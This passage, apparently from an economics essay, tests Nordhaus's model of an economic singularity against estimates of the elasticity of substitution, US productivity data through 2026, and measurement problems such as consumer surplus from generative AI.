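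Newer studies include labor. In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) examine nine industries in eleven European countries and the United States. They average the yearly changes in prices and cost shares over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 to avoid short-run noise. They exclude the information industry, because substitution may work differently there, and adjust wages for changes in workers' skills. Comparing two groups of inputs at a time, they find an elasticity of 0.54 between capital and labor, 0.82 between information and communications technology (software, computers and communications equipment) and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs.

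The estimate of 0.82 is the closest of these to the parameter in Nordhaus's model, because it compares information technology with all other inputs. It implies that information technology's share of costs shrinks slowly as it gets cheaper. If its relative price fell 10% a year, spending on it would fall by about 1.8% a year relative to spending on other inputs, and that ratio would take almost 40 years to halve.

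With more than two inputs, a single elasticity can't describe how a firm responds to a price change. If computers get cheaper, a firm may buy more computers, reorganize its offices and hire different people at once. Bontadini and colleagues therefore also estimate Morishima elasticities, which measure how the ratio of two inputs changes when the price of one changes and the firm adjusts all the others. When the price of information technology falls by 1%, its quantity relative to labor rises by 0.59%. Since this is less than 1%, spending on information technology falls relative to wages. The elasticity is below one for every pair of inputs in the study.

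They then project the shares over 40 years. If information technology gets 10% cheaper each year, its share of costs drops to zero within 30 years and labor's share rises. Labor's share rises even more if research, design, organizational know-how and other intangible assets also get cheaper. This is nearly the reverse of a singularity, but the projection extrapolates far beyond the data. The price of information technology in the sample fell by only 0.6% a year in 2011–2019. The share also reaches zero partly because the equation subtracts about the same number of percentage points each year, however small the share has become. With a constant elasticity, the share would shrink toward zero without reaching it.

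Aum and Shin (2024), in a paper also titled *Is Software Eating the World?*, reach a different answer for software. Using data on individual Korean firms and establishments, they separate software from equipment and estimate an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labor, in line with other firm-level work, but 1.6 between software and labor. They suggest that this split helps explain why economists who study whole economies tend to find elasticities above one while those who study firms find elasticities below it. If 1.6 applied to all information capital, and that capital began with 5% of income, the hand calculation from the previous section would put the 80% mark about 90 years away.

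The two results for software, 0.39 and 1.6, are not strictly comparable. The lower figure sets software against all other inputs in whole industries, while the higher one sets it against labor inside Korean firms. The lower figure may also be too low. Companies increasingly rent software and computing power through the cloud, and national accounts record much of that spending as a running cost instead of investment. Official price indexes also miss some improvements in quality. Bontadini and colleagues warn that both errors bias estimated elasticities downward. Delay has the same effect, because firms have to reorganize before they can make full use of a new technology, and data from the transition show only part of their eventual response. I would not treat either number as settled, and whether software can replace labor depends on which is closer to the truth.

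### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin approached the question through demand. He first set out his argument in September 2005, in response to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and expanded it the following month in *Singularity draft review*. He considered what would happen if computing power became a thousand times cheaper over 20 years. Computers might keep doing mostly the same things, but faster and at almost no cost. Computing's share of the economy would then shrink, and its contribution to growth would fall to zero. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with photography and music, and each would then grow as fast as computing. He gave the example of communications, where he estimated technical progress at 4 or 5% a year for decades and then, from about 1990, at 70% a year for anything that could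 be sent digitally.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Computing's share of spending grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Growth continues at its usual rate of around 3% only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a condition economists call a knife-edge. For an input that makes up a small part of total costs, the elasticity of demand nearly equals the elasticity of substitution with all other inputs, so Quiggin's threshold is almost the same as Nordhaus's.

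Knife-edge results usually make economists suspicious, since there is seldom a reason for a parameter to have exactly the required value. Quiggin offered a possible reason in this case. In weather forecasting, steady improvements in accuracy require exponential increases in computation. Suppose each doubling of computation adds the same amount to the value of a forecast. A weather service will keep buying computing power until another dollar's worth adds only a dollar of value, and it reaches that point at the same total budget whatever the price. If the price halves, it buys exactly twice as much, which is an elasticity of one. (Quiggin called such problems "polynomial," and a reader pointed out that this was the wrong term from complexity theory. The economic argument does not need the term.)

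If most uses of computing were like this, information technology could get cheaper forever without its share of the economy approaching 100% or zero. But it is unclear how many are. Digital cameras, for example, replaced film rather than just improving photography by a constant amount with each doubling of computing power.

Quiggin's estimate of the elasticity has shifted slightly. In 2005 he thought it was somewhat above one, because information technology's share of investment had risen significantly. A commenter on the original post argued that it had to be well above one, because computing had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to every car and phone. When Quiggin republished the essay in November 2026, he said the elasticity had been very close to one in past decades.

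His evidence, the roughly constant share of information technology in the economy, is weaker than it seems, for the reason Diamond and his coauthors gave. An elasticity of 0.8 with a steady supply of new uses for computers would also keep the share constant. So would an elasticity of 1.2 if computing spread slowly because firms found it hard to reorganize. These forces have roughly balanced so far, but we can't infer from this what would happen if the price of computing began to fall much faster, or if computers suddenly became useful for work they could not do before.

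### Computing power and researchers at AI companies

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the companies that build it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily researchers' labor can replace the computing power used in AI experiments. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They regress research computing per employee on the wage divided by the price of computing, so the slope is the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor.

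They estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power in two ways. If research depends on the total amount of computation, the elasticity is 2.58, which means the two are easy to substitute. But AI companies train ever larger models, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If research depends instead on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

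The same price data lead to both results. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests easy substitution. But the cost of one experiment at the largest scale rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests they had no good alternative.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption gives every company the same number of large-scale experiments every year. Wages came partly from job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff.

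Even so, this is better evidence than people in the debate had been using. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and instead used the estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Epoch argued that even that degree of complementarity would make an acceleration driven by software alone die out. But factories have little in common with AI laboratories, where the question is whether abundant digital labor can make up for scarce machines. Nordhaus asks the reverse, whether abundant machines can make up for scarce human labor.

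### Whether past elasticities apply to AI

Almost all of these estimates describe capital that could do only a limited range of tasks. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labor markets in developing countries, notes that Oberfield and Raval's range applies to traditional capital, not specifically to AI. Its model assumes an elasticity of one between physical capital and a bundle of AI and formal workers, but allows other values for the elasticity between AI and those workers. In such an economy, decades of data on buildings and machinery could correctly show an elasticity of one without showing how easily AI can replace formal workers.

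A deeper difficulty is that the aggregate elasticity mixes two kinds of substitution. Bontadini and colleagues illustrate them with a company that makes dance videos. It needs a dancer and a programmer to write the software that turns the performance into a broadcast. Machines may replace the programmer completely, which is substitution within a task. Substitution between tasks would mean using cheap programming to make up for a shortage of dancers, which probably can't be done to any great extent. If machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task and the division of tasks stays the same, only substitution between tasks affects the aggregate elasticity.

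AI may change that division. In the version of the model that Bontadini and colleagues take from Jones and Tonetti, machines do a fraction m of all tasks, and

capital income ÷ labor income ∝ (effective capital per worker)^((e − 1)/e) × (m/(1 − m))^(1/e)

Here e is the elasticity between tasks. Suppose it is 0.5. If effective capital per worker doubles and machines keep doing 40% of tasks, the income ratio halves. If machines go from 40% to 50% of tasks over the same period, the last term rises by a factor of 2.25, and the income ratio increases by 12.5% instead. Nordhaus's regression, run on this episode without a trend, would give an elasticity of about 1.2, even though the true value stayed at 0.5 and the rise in capital's share came entirely from automation.

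Automation is a form of biased technical change in the terms of Diamond and his coauthors, so we cannot tell from the elasticity alone whether an economy is heading for a singularity. An economy with a measured elasticity below one could still be heading for one if machines keep taking over tasks, as the model in *Data-Driven Automation* also implies. A measured value above one may reflect a burst of automation that has already ended.

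The elasticity between tasks might also change. *AI and jobs* criticizes estimates for individual occupations because they treat substitution as a fixed property of technology, when it also depends on how firms organize work. Bontadini and colleagues mention Amazon, which combined the tasks of retailing in a new way rather than just putting cheaper machines into existing shops. They expect their projections to remain a reasonable guide to the direction of change if AI mainly makes intangible assets cheaper to produce and people are still needed to use them. If AI takes over tasks that have so far required human judgment, the elasticities could rise above one, and labor's share would fall instead of rising.

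## Checking whether productivity growth is accelerating

Productivity growth has to rise if the economy is on the path that Nordhaus's model describes. Economists can measure productivity more directly than the elasticity of substitution, which they cannot measure well enough to tell whether an economy could accelerate. Nordhaus called rising output growth the model's most important implication, but he warned that it is a poor guide to causes, because productivity growth can rise for reasons unrelated to machines replacing people.

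### Setting up the comparison

The result of this test can change with the choice of productivity measure, the period studied, the earlier period used for comparison, or the method of allowing for recessions.

Nordhaus accepts either labor productivity or TFP as the measure of productivity. Calculating labor productivity requires only data on output and hours, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter for the nonfarm business sector in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That sector excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, and accounted for about 76% of GDP in 2025. Labor productivity reflects technology, but also investment, management, workers' effort and how fully firms use their capacity. TFP removes the contribution of capital, so it may be a better measure of technical progress.

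But TFP can miss the mechanism in Nordhaus's model. Statisticians try to measure capital in efficiency units, so when firms use more powerful computers, growth accounting attributes their extra output to capital. The improvement raises TFP only in the industry that makes the computers, which may be in another country. Part of the model's acceleration also comes from people accumulating more machines. Labor productivity could therefore surge while TFP stays flat in the early stages of a singularity, but an ordinary investment boom would produce the same pattern.

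Recessions distort both measures. When sales fall, firms often keep workers they expect to need later, so output per hour drops and then rebounds as sales recover. Economists usually deal with this by averaging growth from one business-cycle peak to the next. The Bureau's last two periods begin at the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The current cycle has no end date yet, so its average may still change considerably.

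Growth rates over shorter periods vary so much that they can support almost any answer about whether productivity growth is accelerating. Each rate in this table covers a period ending in the second quarter of 2026 and comes from the Bureau's September 2026 figures. The first is the Bureau's own, and the rest are calculated from its quarterly data.

| Starting quarter | Average growth in labor productivity, % a year |
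|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 2.1 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.3 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2.6 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.3 |

Productivity growth looks fast when measured from early 2025, just after productivity fell, and slow when measured from two quarters later, just after it jumped. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten calculated growth of 2.7% a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, and picked that starting point because growth began to accelerate there. Choosing the start after looking at the data makes a pickup seem larger than it is.

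Revisions add to the uncertainty. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in much of 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth for the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. The Bureau first reported annualized growth of 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026, cut it to 0.3% in June (Quartz, 2026), and had restored it to 0.8% by September. The Bureau also revises TFP. In *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025), it raised its growth figure for private business by 0.2 points, to 1.5%, nine months after first publishing it.

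### What Nordhaus found

Nordhaus used TFP and compared whole decades, which smooths out most of the business cycle. His US series runs from 1890 to 2014 and draws on two sources, one of them Robert Gordon's estimates. In both, TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s, and was much slower after 1970. It averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14. Nordhaus called the result "decidedly negative" for a singularity, even allowing for possible errors in the data.

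The wage test in the 2015 draft was also negative. Real pay across the economy grew by 1.8%, 2.0% and 1.1% a year over three successive periods, so growth was slowest in the last period.

These results rule out a rapid acceleration before 2014, but a slow one could easily have gone undetected. In the earlier hand calculation, information capital with a 5% share of income initially adds 0.65 percentage points to growth. After ten years, its rising share would increase that contribution to only 0.83 points at an elasticity of 1.25, or 1.19 points at an elasticity of 2. At the lower elasticity, a decade on the path to a singularity would change productivity growth by about as much as the Bureau's March 2026 update did.

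### The record since 2019

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labor productivity rose by 2.1% a year in the current business cycle, from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous one, from 2007 to 2019. But 2.1% is also the average since 1947, so productivity growth has recovered from an unusually weak period without yet exceeding its postwar norm.

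Productivity growth was much stronger in the latest quarter. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from 3.6%. That is how much it would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output per hour actually rose by about 1.2% in those three months, and by 2.4% over the past year. A year earlier, productivity growth had reached an annual rate of 5.2% in one quarter, then slowed to 1.6% and 0.8% in the next two. Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) attributed that slowdown to weak output growth.

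The gains are also uneven. Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, rose by 2.9% in 2025. In manufacturing, output per hour has risen by only 0.5% a year since 2019, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) put its growth in the latest quarter at 0.3%. A singularity of the kind Nordhaus describes would eventually have to reach sectors that make physical goods.

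TFP gives a less encouraging picture than labor productivity. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from the Bureau, has these growth rates:

| Year | TFP growth, % |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | −1.1 |
| 2023 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 0.8 |

TFP growth averaged 1.3% over the five years, slightly above Nordhaus's figure for 2000–14. However, 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic, and the average without it is 0.7%. Growth has also slowed in each of the last two years, the opposite of the acceleration being tested for.

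Pay has done worse, with real hourly compensation in the nonfarm business sector rising by 2.5% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025, then falling by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Higher inflation caused most of the recent change, since hourly pay before adjusting for inflation still rose by 3.7%. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), the Wells Fargo economist Nicole Cervi says that few people are changing jobs. Workers usually switch to get higher pay or a job that suits them better, so the lack of switching may hold back both wages and productivity.

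With this update, Nordhaus's wage test is still negative. But it is weaker evidence than the productivity test, because if machines were perfect substitutes for people, we would expect productivity to rise while pay stagnated. Inflation and a slow labor market can have the same effect for a year or two, so the recent data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The argument over 2025

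In early 2026, before official productivity figures for 2025 were available, economists disagreed about whether an AI boom had begun. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab behind the Transformation Tracker, estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the past decade's average of 1.4%. As Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, his case rested on a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, even though the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace.

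A week later, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, in The Economist, used GDP and total hours worked to estimate productivity growth of 1.9%, which would be slightly below the long-run average. It also noted that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not especially unusual.

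As of September 2026, the official figure is 2.1%, closer to The Economist's estimate and well below the 3.0% recorded for 2024. Measured from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, growth was 2.5%, closer to Brynjolfsson's number.

The early evidence looked stronger than it was for two reasons. First, when Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters were tracking fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 3.7%, but the first official estimate was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. Second, productivity is measured per hour worked, not per job. Although job growth collapsed in 2025, firms did not use fewer hours of labor. Hours worked in nonfarm business rose by 0.4%, after falling by 0.1% in 2024.

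#### How much AI could explain

The Economist estimated AI's contribution to productivity from how much people use it. Generative AI was involved in 4.1% of work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. Studies of real workplaces find that people are 15 to 30% more productive on average when they use it. Multiplying the increase by these gains suggests that AI added roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points to productivity. The Economist considers this almost certainly too generous because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively, while some spend it correcting poor AI output.

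Even half a point in one year does not imply lasting acceleration. If AI makes an hour of work 20% more productive, it has to spread to another 5% of all work hours every year to add one point to growth. That source of growth would run out once AI had spread to every hour. For growth to keep rising, AI would have to keep getting better at the work it already does, or do more of that work without people. Brynjolfsson has found a small group of "power users" who automate whole workstreams and finish in hours what used to take weeks. Their use of AI is closer to what a singularity would require than that of the average worker who asks a chatbot for help with an email, but they were too few to have much effect on national statistics.

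Some industry data support a larger effect. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed out that output in information and communications industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He attributed earlier job cuts to overhiring in the pandemic, but thought continued cuts during a boom implied a large contribution from AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no such effect in new data on the wider economy.

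#### Investment, the workforce and the cycle

The official data allow a rough breakdown of growth in 2025. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labor input by 1.1%. Labor input includes changes in the make-up of the workforce as well as hours. Combined inputs grew by 1.7%, which implies a weight of about 0.375 on capital. With hours growing by 0.4%, capital per hour rose by about 2.3%. The contributions to labor productivity growth are then approximately:

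| Source | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 0.9 |
| Change in the make-up of the workforce | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.8 |

The breakdown is approximate because the figures for hours and TFP come from separate releases. Still, more than half of the growth came from sources other than TFP. The Economist also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after removing the effect of investment, much of it in AI infrastructure.

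This is strong evidence that AI does not yet make workers much more efficient. It matters less for Nordhaus's question, because growth in his model accelerates as information capital accumulates. However, the breakdown does not separate information capital, such as servers, from other capital, such as trucks, and it covers only one year. An investment boom that ended after a few years would leave productivity higher but would not keep raising its growth rate.

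The workforce may also have changed in ways that raise average productivity without making anyone more productive. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and temporary employment fell sharply. The headline measure excludes farms, so the loss of farm workers would not affect it directly. Some of the growth in 2025 was also a cyclical rebound, since productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.9% in the first quarter before growing at 4.2% and 5.2% in the next two.

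More than one of these explanations could be correct. Output keeps growing faster than hours worked, which Hiring Lab (2026) sees as an emerging structural shift. It lists greater efficiency, better allocation of workers and early effects of AI as possible causes. If AI is the cause, productivity should rise most where firms use it most, and the gains should outlast the current business cycle. Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

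### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson interpreted 2025 as the start of the "harvest phase" of a productivity J-curve, an idea he helped develop. A powerful new technology requires firms to redesign their work, train people and organize their data. This effort is a kind of investment because it increases later production, but national accounts record little of it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would, and rises once the investment starts to increase production.

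Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output with 100 hours of work. Firms then move 4 of those hours from production to redesigning how they operate. Recorded output falls to 96 and measured productivity falls by 4%, although each hour spent on production yields as much as before. When the redesign is complete, the 4 hours return to production and every hour yields 6% more than it did originally, so output rises to 106.

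Productivity has risen by 10.4% from the bottom of the curve, but the true improvement is only 6%. The rest comes from people going back to their usual work. The accounts also leave the new methods out of the capital stock, so the returns on those methods appear as TFP. Measured productivity can therefore exaggerate technical progress during a harvest phase, after hiding it during the investment phase.

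The effect on growth is temporary. If firms kept 4% of their hours on redesign every year, the level of measured productivity would stay lower, but its growth rate would recover. The J-curve can therefore explain decades of slow growth only if firms keep devoting a larger share of their activity to assets that the accounts miss. It also does not imply a singularity, because a one-time reorganization does not raise productivity growth permanently.

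History provides some support for the idea. The Economist gives the example of early factories, which gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the factory floors. Personal computers also spread for years before productivity growth picked up, and much of the revival in the 1990s came from retailers that had used computers to transform logistics and inventory.

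The recent data do not fit a harvest phase that began in 2025. Generative AI came into wide use after the end of 2022, so productivity growth should have been weak while firms adapted and stronger afterward. Instead, labor productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, and TFP growth slowed from 1.6% in 2023 to 0.8% in 2025. The Economist cites a survey that also conflicts with Brynjolfsson's timing. In it, Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and coauthors found that executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week and that nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labor productivity. If firms have barely begun to reorganize, as The Economist concludes, they have few productivity gains to harvest yet.

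A defender of the J-curve could reply that the pandemic recovery masked the dip, or that firms began investing in AI long before chatbots, which would make the weak years before 2019 the bottom of the curve. Either may be true, but a theory that explains both low and high productivity can fit almost any series unless the dates of the dip and the rise are set in advance. Company data could provide a better test. The evidence would count against the J-curve if firms that reorganized around AI did no better several years later than similar firms that had not, if productivity growth was slow without any increase in spending on training and redesign, or if growth stayed at its old rate after a long period of such spending.

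### The boom of 1995–2004

The best recent comparison is the boom that followed the spread of computers and the internet. From 1995 to 2004, American labor productivity grew by roughly 3% a year, about twice its pace over the previous two decades. By the end of that period, output per hour was about 14% higher than it would have been with growth of 1.5% a year. Since 2019, productivity has grown 0.6 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle. By mid-2026, output per hour was about 4% higher than it would have been at the previous cycle's rate.

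Productivity growth in 2024 matched the average of the earlier boom, and the 2.7% that Batten found for the period from 2023 came close. But the boom lasted nine years, while the first figure covers only one year and the second is measured from a favorable starting point. To repeat the boom from 2024 onward, productivity would have to grow by about 3% a year until the early 2030s, and growth has already fallen short of that in 2025.

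The earlier boom also shows how this test can give a false alarm. An economist who ran it in 2004 would have found that productivity growth had doubled and information technology was a plausible cause. Growth then slowed to 1.5% a year in the cycle that began in 2007. A single step up in the growth rate, even one that lasts a decade, looks at first like a rate that will keep rising.

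## Checking whether the statistics miss the growth

The productivity record shows no lasting acceleration, but this would mean little if official statistics missed much of what the economy produces. Nordhaus therefore made that possibility his sixth test. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and Hal Varian later raised the same puzzle in his complaint about Silicon Valley.

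### How better quality disappears from GDP

Growth in real output is roughly growth in spending minus the change in prices, so a price index that doesn't fully account for quality improvements understates growth. Suppose spending on mobile phones grows by 3% a year while the official price index for phones falls by 8%. Recorded output then grows by about 11%. If phones improve so fast that the price of a given quality falls by 18%, true growth is about 21%, 10 percentage points more than recorded.

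Phones are hard to adjust for quality because each new model combines many improvements. Nordhaus reports that, as of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit quality adjustment for them. In his example, the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and took pictures about as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200. Varian estimated that the number of photos people take had risen 20-fold. Nordhaus put the resulting benefit very roughly at $25 billion in 2015, about 10% of what American consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. That benefit built up over many years, so its effect on growth in any one year was much smaller.

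An error of constant size cannot hide an acceleration. If the statistics miss half a percentage point of growth every year, recorded growth is too low, but it still rises when actual growth rises. To hide an acceleration, the error would have to grow, and Nakamura (2020) argued in *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.* that it had. To hide growth of 20% a year behind a recorded 2%, price indexes would have to overstate inflation by 18 percentage points a year on average across all spending, including rent and food.

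### Technology that businesses buy

Businesses buy most information technology, and errors in measuring their purchases tend to show up as productivity growth elsewhere. Suppose software makes up 10% of an airline's costs and becomes 50% better in a year, but statisticians record no improvement. The airline uses the software to fill more seats and carries 5% more passengers with the same planes and staff.

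| Growth over the year | True | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 50% | 0% |
| The airline's combined inputs | 5% | 0% |
| Passengers carried | 5% | 5% |
| The airline's TFP | 0% | 5% |

In the statistics, progress made in the software industry appears as the airline's. But total output is correct, because GDP counts the passengers' trips and not the software the airline used up in providing them.

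Nordhaus applies this reasoning to all business purchases, but it is exactly right only for things a firm uses up within the year, such as rented software. Servers and other long-lived equipment count as investment, which is part of GDP. If statisticians miss an improvement in servers made in the United States, they understate GDP in the year a firm buys them, even if the firm's own TFP later looks too high. For imported servers the error mostly cancels, because GDP excludes imports.

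### The test of other industries

The airline example suggests an indirect test. If information technology were improving much faster than the statistics show, TFP should grow rapidly, and perhaps accelerate, in industries that use the technology but don't make it. The test works best where output is easy to measure. Nordhaus mentions steel and corn as good cases, and financial and health services as bad ones.

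He used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' industry figures for 1987–2014. Computers and electronics stood out, with TFP growth of 7.6% a year over the whole period. The runner-up, air transportation, managed 2.7%. A selection of his results shows how little the other industries had in common:

| Industry | TFP growth 1987–2000, % a year | TFP growth 2000–2014, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 11.0 | 4.5 |
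| Air transportation | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Rail transportation | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Trucking | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Crops and livestock | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Primary metals | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Oil and gas extraction | −1.6 | 3.5 |
| Data processing and internet publishing | −5.0 | 3.0 |

TFP growth rose in airlines, as the theory predicts, but fell in railways and trucking, which also use computers to plan routes and loads. It rose in only nine of the 28 industries on Nordhaus's list outside computers and the information sector, and he counted the test as negative.

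Part of the slowdown in computers and electronics may be a measurement error. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) cite research by Byrne and coauthors showing that official price indexes for semiconductors missed much of the fall in prices. If that error grew after 2000, the industries that bought the chips should have shown faster TFP growth, but most did not.

The test can detect large errors but not small ones. The effect on an industry's TFP growth is roughly the share of its costs that goes to information technology multiplied by the yearly error. With a share of 5% and an error of 10% a year, recorded TFP growth would be half a point too high. Changes in industries' growth between the two periods ranged from −6.5 to +8 points, so half a point would be undetectable in a single industry and hard to detect even in the average. Something else could also have slowed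 these industries while better computers were helping them. Nordhaus's result therefore makes a hidden explosion very unlikely before 2014, but doesn't rule out a modest amount of missed growth.

### A bound for consumer technology

When consumers buy the technology themselves, the improvement can't show up in a later industry's figures. To see how much this might matter, Nordhaus added up domestic purchases from eleven information technology sectors in 2002. They totaled $1,217 billion, about 11% of GDP. Consumers made 23% of these purchases, or about 2.5% of GDP.

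He then supposed that official figures understate productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he called "surely an upper bound." The 2017 revision gives the effect on the whole economy as 0.025% a year, but this is an arithmetic slip. The effect is 10% of 2.5%, or 0.25 percentage points a year, ten times the printed figure.

Another calculation in the same appendix confirms the correction. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that official statistics understated growth in telecommunications by about 2 points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. Nordhaus applied this estimate to the sector's 2.3% share of consumer spending and correctly got an effect of about 0.05 points. The measurement error in the corrected calculation is five times as large and the sector is of similar size, so the effect cannot be half as large.

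Nordhaus concluded that the error "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown, but that is not true of the corrected bound. An error that large would raise TFP growth in 2000–14 from 1.0% to 1.25% a year. If the error began only after the boom of 1995–2004, it would also explain about a sixth of the later fall in labor productivity growth from roughly 3% to 1.5%. His conclusion about the singularity still holds, because TFP growth of 1.25% is slow and the bound assumes an implausibly large error.

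### What free AI services are worth to their users

GDP records little or nothing when someone uses a free chatbot to plan a trip or understand a medical letter. The Stanford lab's GDP-B project (the B stands for benefits) tries to measure these gains by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount traces a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the average value per user. Anyone who gives up a paid subscription also saves its price, so the answers measure surplus rather than total value.

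| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total rose to $183 billion in a third survey in July 2026. All of the increase since March came from user growth, as the average value per user fell slightly.

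These totals are rough. The average is more than ten times the median, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the surplus. The calculation also caps each valuation at $500, although 12% of respondents refused that amount in March 2026. If all of them would have refused $1,000 too, the average would be $60 higher and the total about $255 billion. The total depends equally on the number of users. In an earlier calculation, Collis combined the same $98 a month with 82 million users and got $97 billion a year instead of $116 billion.

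The estimates may also be too high. The survey question was hypothetical, and people may ask for more money than they would actually accept. Almost half of the respondents use AI at work, so their answers may include benefits that already appear in GDP as their employers' output.

Even taken at face value, the surplus adds little to economic growth. It rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, about 0.2% of an American GDP of roughly $31 trillion. That is close to the corrected bound for consumer technology. To add one percentage point to growth, the surplus would have to rise by more than $300 billion in a year, and to produce a hidden acceleration, the yearly increase would have to keep getting larger. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to use GDP-B in its tracker in place of Nordhaus's mismeasurement test, which would show whether such an acceleration is happening.

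### Whether AI could outgrow the old errors

Counting improvements in AI quality as additional output gives a much larger estimate. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by about 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching $219 billion. When they adjust for quality, using the falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score, they find that AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. If all the improvement passed into final goods and services, it would add 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

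They present these figures as an upper bound, and the true effect is probably far smaller. A model that scores higher on a difficult test is no more useful to someone who only wants an email shortened. More importantly, businesses use much of the AI output to make other products. When a law firm drafts more contracts with AI and sells them, GDP already includes the contracts, just as it includes the airline's extra passengers. GDP misses the growth only if the final product is free or its quality is hard to measure.

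That exception could become important because statisticians measure the output of law, medicine and education poorly, and AI might be especially useful in those fields. If a doctor with an AI system makes fewer wrong diagnoses in the same number of appointments, recorded output may not change. Nordhaus's industry test would also be weaker in these fields than it was for computers in railways or steel mills.

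Research on earlier technology still gives reason to doubt that the statistics miss much growth. Korinek and McKelvey accept the findings of Byrne and coauthors in 2016 and of Chad Syverson in 2017 that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown. The slowdown's pattern across countries didn't fit that explanation either. Korinek and McKelvey do not think errors in measuring AI materially affect headline growth today, but they expect this could change. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so people's time and attention limited the gains. AI may replace the people, which would remove that limit.

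But if AI replaced labor on a large scale, GDP would be unlikely to miss the gains. If a free chatbot took over the work of tax preparers, their former customers could spend their savings on other things, and the preparers could produce something else. GDP might dip during the transition, especially if the preparers stayed unemployed, but it would include the new spending and production in full. Korinek and McKelvey expect the price of AI services to fall more slowly once AI competes mainly with human wages instead of with older AI. AI's growing capacity would then raise measured GDP more directly.

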